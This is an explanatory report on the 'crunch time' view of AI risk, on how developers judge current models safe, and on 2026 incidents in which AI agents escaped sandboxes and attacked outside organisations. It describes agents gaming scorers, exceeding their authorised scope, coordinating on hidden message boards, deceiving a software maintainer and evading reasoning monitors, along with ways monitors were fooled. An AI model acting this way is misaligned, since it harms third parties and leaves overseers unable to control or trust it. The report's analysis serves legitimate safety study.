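# Crunch time: the view that AI risk peaks as systems reach human research ability

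## What is crunch time, and who believes in it?

Many AI safety researchers use "crunch time" to mean a short period in which AI systems do most AI research, progress speeds up, and people could lose control over the outcome. These researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing grave harm, including human extinction. A common view in the field has been that current models are fairly safe and that the main danger arrives when AI systems approach, and then pass, the ability of human AI researchers. Most of the statements of that view below date from 2022 to 2025, and their judgements that current models are safe apply only to the models that existed at the time.

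Ajeya Cotra gave one of the fullest accounts of crunch time in October 2025, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. She had spent years on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and has since joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She said that if AI fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company, and perhaps at all of them, ten, twenty or thirty years of expected progress might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. The systems at the start of that period "might not be that dangerous", but their successors would be. By default, she expected it to take about twelve months to get from automated research to a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, which nobody could control and which could easily take over the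 world.

The twelve months is a rough guess, and elsewhere in the interview she spoke of six months, eighteen months, two years and six years. She was clearer that the time should be used to move as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people against the next generation of it. She also thought twelve months was too little, and said she would vote to stretch the transition to ten years or more.

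### How companies build and test the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. A company builds one in two broad stages. In pretraining, a program with billions of adjustable numbers predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next batch slightly better. In reinforcement learning, the program attempts tasks and receives a score. The score can come from a person who approves or disapproves of the result, or from an automatic check, such as whether code ran. Cotra credits this hard-to-fake signal for much of AI's strength at coding. The model's skills and aims emerge from the adjustments rather than being written by hand, and researchers understand only part of what goes on inside.

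Companies run benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks, and publish the results when they release a model. They also run risk evaluations, which Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, described in *The Checklist* (September 2024) as tests of how much risk a system would pose if the company deployed it without safeguards. He did not expect anyone to be able to write down the passing criteria in advance for models near human ability. Developers would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

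Cotra saw two gaps in this arrangement. Models reach the top of each benchmark before their scores are evidence of a threat to the world, so even a perfect score on the 2025 tests would not have shown her that an AI could take over. The scores also come out at release, when a company may already be using a stronger model among its own staff. Researchers call this internal deployment, and most of crunch time could happen during it.

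### Misalignment and scheming

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. Misalignment can arise without malice, because training reinforces whatever the evaluator scores well, and evaluators make mistakes. For example, a model might write a program and tamper with the test environment so that the program appears to work better than it does. If the evaluator misses the tampering, training makes the model more likely to tamper again.

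Scheming is a worse problem, in which a misaligned system deliberately deceives people and hides its aims until it can act on them. It is hard to test for because a system that behaves well only while it is weak can give the same answers on every test as one that does what people want. Bowman expected models to become able to recognise when they were being evaluated, and wanted separate evidence that the evaluations could be trusted. In 2024 he still ranked scheming as a smaller problem for the time being than the limits of human attention or reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing the task as intended.

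### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

The automation of AI research depends on how much of the work of building better AI is done by AI, and on how much humans still direct and check that work. If a company's models write all the code but its staff approve every change, the company can only go as fast as the staff can read. Cotra said AI would also have to do most of the managing and reviewing for things to go "crazy fast". Until then, AI's contribution is usually measured by uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it.

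An intelligence explosion is the feedback loop that might follow, in which each AI builds a better one and years of progress shrink into months. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought whose work Cotra recommended, points out that better software is only one part of a closed loop. The loop also includes the chips that models run on, the factories that make the chips, and the machines that build the factories' equipment. Cotra expected AI to automate the physical part later, perhaps a year or two after it outdid human experts at computer work. The crunch-time argument is mostly about the software loop, which could start with the chips that companies already own.

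Writers pick slightly different milestones for when all this begins:

- **Human-level research ability** is the ability to do the work of a skilled AI researcher, from choosing a question to interpreting the result.
- A **superhuman AI researcher**, in the usage of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can take over all of AI research, though perhaps not other work.
- **Transformative AI**, in Bowman's usage, could replace people in every job that can be done remotely, AI research included.
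- **Top-expert-dominating AI**, a term Cotra takes from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, beats the best human experts at every task done on a computer. In October 2025 she expected it in the early 2030s.

The differences matter because a system that was brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else would start crunch time without helping much with biodefence, diplomacy or, in an unlucky case, even safety research.

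### Four claims that people tend to run together

A person can accept some of these and reject the rest.

1. Present models are fairly safe: they could not cause a catastrophe.
2. Danger rises steeply as AI systems near human-level research ability.
3. The dangerous period is short, but long enough to use.
4. Preparation now will pay off then.

The claim that danger rises steeply depends on risk and capability rising together. Bowman said his whole scheme assumes this, and that nothing guarantees it. If a fairly weak model turned out to be very dangerous, or a very strong one harmless, the view would be wrong about when the danger is greatest.

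Cotra listed three conditions for making use of this period. AI systems must become good enough to change safety research before they become uncontrollable, people must notice the period approaching, and it must last at least six months or a year without an extraordinary slowdown in AI development. If an AI crossed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan would fail, and probably nobody would notice in time. Someone can therefore agree that danger peaks near human research ability and still doubt that the period can be used to reduce it.

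People who expect crunch time disagree about how to prepare for it. Cotra would favour work that takes years whatever happens, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting governments used to the idea of a treaty, because she thinks AI systems will be better placed than people to do much of the rest. Bowman, who was writing for a company and listed many preparatory goals, thought most of the work would come before transformative AI arrived. Cotra also said that crunch time isn't "100% a special thing", only a prediction about when many hard-to-automate tasks become easier to automate, and that nobody should wait for it before using AI on safety problems.

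### Where the idea came from

The core of the plan is older than the terms now used for it. In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In the software business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that works. Leike suspected that humans might never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, but they might still manage to build a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The system would not have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. He also thought people find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one, so a model could offer a million ideas and people would only have to pick out the best.

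Leike raised the main objection himself. Day-to-day alignment research looks a lot like other machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. He answered that companies would very likely automate machine-learning research anyway. He may be right, but he concedes that AI will start to speed up safety work and everything else at the same time, which is why the period is a crunch.

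Holden Karnofsky, who ran the AI work at Open Philanthropy, noted on his blog, Cold Takes, that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ran from about 1% to about 99%, and he doubted that arguing about a distant future would narrow the range. In 2022 he tried what he called nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like the present one. These were conditional exercises more than forecasts. An imaginary company, Magma, believes that it is within a year of transformative AI and has between six months and two years before a rival gets there. It has to make its own systems safe, then use them to strengthen defences, do alignment research and help stop others from deploying unsafe ones. In 2023 Karnofsky acknowledged that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable, but he thought that could be long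 enough to get a lot done with AI systems doing the research.

OpenAI made the idea a programme in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, argued that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision and that humans will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They therefore proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. The plan was to use AI to help judge the work of other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the techniques catch them. The summary of Leike's interview about the plan on episode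 *24* (2023) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, called for a "trustworthy" automated researcher. Trustworthiness matters because an untrustworthy researcher could sabotage the research it was there to do.

Bowman's *Checklist* then laid out the sequence in three chapters. He wrote it as his own view, warning that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points.

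| Chapter | State of the best models | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative | Make early transformative AI safe enough to use, and get tests and security ready |
| 2. Making the AI systems do our homework | Transformative, but not dramatically superhuman in most fields | Use AI to work out how to align much stronger systems |
| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | Ideally nothing new: the main safety problems should already be solved |

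The required level of safety rises very fast between these chapters. For the first transformative systems, Bowman could accept some misalignment, because developers would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a global catastrophe. He also wanted a modest safety tax, meaning the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making a system safe, so that companies could sell the safe systems. By the end of Chapter 2, he wanted the core problems of alignment fully solved, or an almost equally difficult substitute that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. A company that reached Chapter 3 without either would be unlikely to recover from a major error. Cotra's crunch time corresponds roughly to the passage from Chapter 2 to Chapter 3, which Bowman warned could be abrupt even if Chapter 2 itself arrived gradually.

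A commenter on Bowman's post placed part of the danger earlier, arguing that once AI can speed up AI research more than fivefold, a hostile state will go to great lengths to steal it. The strongest security would then have to be in place during Chapter 2, when Bowman's plan has that work still unfinished. The objection is fair, and it shows how the three-chapter scheme can mislead, because it ties each level of risk to a level of capability when the risk of theft or misuse may follow a different schedule.

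### The map of positions

Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe AI as taking a growing part in their safety work, though some are more explicit than others about expecting a specific crunch time. The idea also has support outside the companies. One main strategy in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is to hand AI systems virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. The nonprofit argues that refusing to defer becomes less and less practical, and that methods for containing untrusted systems stop working once the systems are capable enough.

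Most people who plan around crunch time are researchers with moderate views. They take AI catastrophe seriously but think it can be avoided with achievable effort. Cotra, for example, is "fairly optimistic" about using early transformative systems to manage the next generation, though far from sure it will work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is more pessimistic and regards disaster as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is less worried and expects AI to be an ordinary technology whose effects spread gradually, as those of earlier inventions did.

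People at both ends of this range could agree that present models are fairly safe, but they disagree with the moderates on different points. Cotra described the view in Yudkowsky's book as one where somebody develops superintelligence rather suddenly and unpredictably, leaving no usable period between present models and superintelligence. Narayanan's side doubts that the steep climb will happen at all. Cotra reported that people with this view point to a century or more of roughly 2% annual economic growth, during which electricity, television and computers all arrived without a visible jump. Those who expect a jump point to the previous ten thousand years, over which growth rates rose many times over. Cotra said she was partial to this second reading.

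Even after arguing with each other, people who have thought carefully about AI's peak effect on economic growth give estimates ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has made the disagreement harder to resolve. Cotra was on a panel where about seven of the ten speakers expected AI that could do everything humans can do by 2030, yet eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI.

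## Why are current models judged unable to cause a catastrophe?

AI companies publish formal judgements on whether their models could cause a catastrophe, but these cover only some of the ways that could happen. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it considered only the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and called that risk "very low but not negligible". It left out threats in which people deliberately use a model to do harm.

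A model could contribute to a catastrophe long before one happens. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes the kind of system the company worries about. People rely on it heavily, and it has wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. Such a system might make a later global catastrophe much more likely in a way that nobody could undo. A model that planted a flaw in its successor's training would fit this description, even if nothing went wrong for years.

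Developers separately assess the harm that people could do with a model, and those assessments are less reassuring. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities by level, with Critical above High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

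Both companies therefore rely on safeguards to keep their best models from helping malicious people, rather than assuming the models are too weak to help. The claim that present models are fairly safe is mostly about what a model might do by its own choice.

### Ability, aims and monitoring

Current models are judged unable to cause a catastrophe for three reasons. They cannot do something catastrophic without anyone noticing, they show no stable aim that would lead them to try, and monitoring would probably catch them if they tried.

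Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three and, unlike a system card, covers all the company's models at once. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills for doing harm unnoticed. The next three are about aims: the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, hidden, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and the expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. The report then covers safeguards, which Anthropic thought were likely to prevent a catastrophe from the known or context-dependent kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind. So the safeguards are weakest if the claim about aims turns out to be badly wrong.

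Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February argued first from the model's aims, citing what the company expected based on earlier models and then tests that had found no dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals. By August, the argument started with ability instead.

OpenAI has less room to argue that its models are safe because they lack ability, at least in cybersecurity, since skill at attacking computer systems is as useful to a misaligned model as to a criminal. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's response, which was that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security, against both misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by the models. This argument relies on monitoring and containment, supported by some testing of the models' aims.

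Inability is the most reassuring of the three supports while it lasts. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its aims are, so nobody has to trust the model or the people watching it. But this support is bound to fail eventually, because AI companies are working as hard as they can to make their models more capable.

### How the evidence on ability wears out

Anthropic used to rule out danger with a set of automated AI research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked the skills to speed up AI research meaningfully. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. On one that involved making a piece of code run faster, Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human effort, and Opus 5 reached about 449-fold. The company now publishes these results only for comparison and says they no longer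 show that a model falls short of its risk thresholds.

In their place Anthropic relies mainly on its own staff's experience. Staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This is evidence, but much weaker than a test the model failed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's card for the model it released in November 2026, Mowshowitz complains that these verdicts are "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He also wanted to know which results would have led to a different answer, though he thinks most of the decisions have been good.

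The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, so they don't establish that a model could spread through real, defended systems. But the results, which used to be good evidence that models lacked these skills, are now evidence that models have much of what they would need.

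Covert skills have moved in the same direction, though less steadily. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covered secret keeping and opaque reasoning, which is thinking a model does without writing it down. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had higher stealth rates than some recent models on two test suites, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, but lower rates than Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities, according to Mowshowitz, though not strong enough to overturn the company's first claim.

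Those covert capabilities also weakened the claims about the model's aims. The claims rest partly on testers having looked for a hidden aim and found none, which is weaker evidence when the model is better at hiding things. Anthropic accepted this but argued that its conclusions had enough other support. That may be right for Mythos 5.2, but the three supports aren't independent, and a jump in ability can weaken more than one of them.

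### Where ability has already stopped protecting anyone

In biology, Anthropic no longer relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that its recent models do. It protects them with classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers in real time), access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. With these protections, it calls the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible".

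Such protections can fail without the developer noticing, a risk that doesn't arise if the model lacks the relevant skill. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's admission that a gap in its chemical and biological classifier coverage had lasted eleven months before the company noticed.

For the harder CB-2 threshold, Anthropic still argues that its models lack the necessary ability, but some of the evidence is weak. In one trial, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Two runs of an early version of Opus 5 got stuck checking their own work, and one produced 17 designs and the other none. Three runs can't establish much, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the experiment at scale, but it thought it had learned something from the failures that narrower tests miss.

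By November the models were helping experts more. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the CB-2 threshold, but he doubted that this method would give advance warning of the model that crosses it.

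### What good behaviour in tests can show

The evidence about Opus 5's aims was good on its face. It was Anthropic's most aligned model to date in the automated audit of its behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, Anthropic caught it occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to get into a service without permission. In one case, an early version that had lost its login tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in each kind of incident the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sign that the model had a separate goal, deliberately underperformed on tests, or tried to escape oversight.

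A rate of 0.01% would be ten thousand out of a hundred million outputs, and it covers only what the monitors noticed. Anthropic did not treat the incidents as a significant risk because a model that breaks rules to finish its work isn't scheming. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases of this sort, some on US government websites, which the company judged to have done minimal harm.

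A bigger difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, reported in September 2025, the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. A single run is weak evidence about the rate in other models, but later system cards report similar findings. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found elevated levels in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models.

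Scheming is harder to test for when a model can recognise tests, because the more often it does so, the less we can infer from a clean result about how it behaves when nobody is checking. Recognising a test doesn't prove bad intent, since most people who notice they are sitting an exam aren't hiding anything.

Anthropic's main answer to models recognising tests is to make the tests resemble real work. It used its own code and drew on real sessions that would have given a model a particularly good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety research. It concluded that test recognition was unlikely to have significantly undermined its assessment of Opus 5. That seems reasonable for a model that recognises only some tests, since bad behaviour should show up in the others. It would be much less reassuring for a model that almost always knew it was being tested. Anthropic's August report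 listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

The quality of the tests also matters. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advised other developers in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company wrote that calling a model safer than its predecessor only means that it scored better on tests somebody built.

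### Monitoring and readable reasoning

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a general case for detection in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He recalled a colleague's remark that a house's alarm deters burglars more than its lock does. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. Barak was writing about people who misuse models, but the argument carries over fairly well to a misaligned model, which would also have to stay hidden every time it acted.

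In at least one serious attempt to evade monitoring, a researcher from METR, the measurement nonprofit that Cotra joined, spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

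This conclusion depends on models doing their planning in text that somebody can read. Today's most capable models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text has a large advantage if a model can plan complicated sabotage only by writing the plan down. METR's experiment becomes much more worrying if the model can keep the plan out of the text, because the experiment then shows that modest effort was enough.

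Models' written reasoning is getting harder to rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on the subject, with tests of how far a model can control what its reasoning reveals and how well it can evade a monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

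This also makes test recognition harder to measure. Researchers often notice that a model has recognised a test because its written reasoning mentions it, so a model that recognises tests without mentioning them will look less aware than it is. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already sometimes did this.

Monitoring is also incomplete. In October 2026 Anthropic filed documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its stock-market listing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* highlighted the passages on oversight, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it does not monitor every internal and external use of its models and may miss subtle or widely scattered misbehaviour. Anthropic also said that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing misaligned aims. Companies have legal reasons to list every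 risk they can think of in such a filing, so the tone is gloomier than in a system card, but Anthropic states the gap in monitoring as a fact.

METR also examined means, motive and opportunity, which closely match the three supports, in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a third-party summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' AI agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for starting "minimal" rogue deployments, in which agents run outside their developer's control. None of the three supports was strong enough to rule out a small escape, so the case against catastrophe has to rest on the difference between a small escape and one that people couldn't reverse.

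### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman and Karnofsky, whose plans for this period are described in the previous section, helped write the first of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It covers the models that Anthropic was offering in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's verdicts since then on the risk from misalignment are as follows.

| Date | What the verdict covers | Risk |
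|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models on offer in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, at about the Mythos Preview level |
| August 2026 | All of Anthropic's models | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, then Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
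| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The change came in August, three weeks after the Opus 5 card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company attributed it to greater uncertainty after its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which the next section covers. The judgment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to the August report.

These labels are not very precise. In June, Anthropic (2026) had to correct the card for Mythos 5 because the summary gave the risk as "low" and the full text gave it as "very low". Someone who read only the summary would have thought the rating changed two months before it did.

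Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the verdicts, but under tight limits. METR (2026) accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Mowshowitz objects to this kind of reassurance in his *Claude Opus 4.8*. He argues that if ability keeps rising, the true risk rises until disaster happens, and the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against that. METR's use of the point was narrower, because it judged one model on that model's own record. But such a record exists only for models that the public can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was keeping a model more powerful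 than its best public one for internal use, so public use will not test that model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR and described their check as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it asked for no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that risk is low.

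METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release. It tested whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. METR had far more private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

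### What the moderates say

Some researchers have become much less worried. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported the change and some of his reasons. He finds current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using trusted, weaker models to watch stronger ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had quit his AI safety job the month before, believes that models pick up human values fairly naturally from the human text they learn from. He also thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, because progress has been smooth and no new model will be able to take over suddenly.

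Others acknowledge the same progress but put more weight on the models' limited ability. Leike, who now leads a safety research team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and nobody has yet seen how well present methods work for that. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says the basic methods for using AI to oversee AI have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

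These arguments concern how long the reassurance will hold more than whether it was justified. Dalrymple's estimate could be right and the chance of extinction could still be one in twenty or higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the problems are especially likely to appear when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they could do, including hiding their actions, then expands radically. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

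## Did the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 overturn that judgement?

The break-ins of 2026 weakened but didn't overturn the judgement that current models can't cause a catastrophe. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with their work. The known harm was small, and the agents seem mostly to have been trying to finish their tasks or score well on them. The judgement rested on the models' limited ability, their lack of harmful aims, and monitoring. The break-ins weakened confidence in monitoring the most, because some agents had been misbehaving for weeks or months before their developers understood what was happening.

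Most of the best-documented cases began in cybersecurity tests. For these tests, developers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do without them. They usually rely on a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to keep the model away from real systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and the agents rarely gave up.

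OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store, and then used it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and a third investigator, is the main outside account of what followed. It reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in under a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

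The agents apparently broke in to learn how the scoring worked. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail anyone who cheated. So they tried to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of finding clues about it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags at the start, and their days of hacking gained them nothing.

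The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers.

Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI described one that stopped because it decided it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

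OpenAI could have found out much sooner. Agents first used the software store as a message board in May, during training. An internal team saw some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

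Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, more than two months after the first message. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* pointed out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

METR's account also has limits. The investigators had six days on site, OpenAI chose which dates they could study, and they weren't allowed to examine the break-in to OpenAI's own network. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The counts of agents and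 messages are probably about right. The account of motives is less certain, though the agents' written reasoning supports it.

### The other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. It found that in six of 141,006 runs a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each of the six, the model was working on a fictional hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

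The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it worked out that the company was real, but that never made it stop. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. It had considered that the attack might be real, but concluded again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model broke into another organisation's application, realised that the target was real, and stopped.

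The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several made-up people to press one of the project's maintainers into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it admitted that agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

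More incidents became public in September. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered an agent that got into a government health statistics site, with no sign that it had reached patient records. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) grouped this with other cases from training or evaluation, including agents that reached a research organisation's private data and altered somebody else's database. After a report that its agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI admitted that they had turned wiki sites into message boards and said it needed to be more open about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that researchers saw signs that OpenAI staff had probably known about the German site and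 shut the agents down.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run. A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody has described Astra's behaviour as a break-in, but it involved the same fault, acting beyond one's authority, and OpenAI found it before release.

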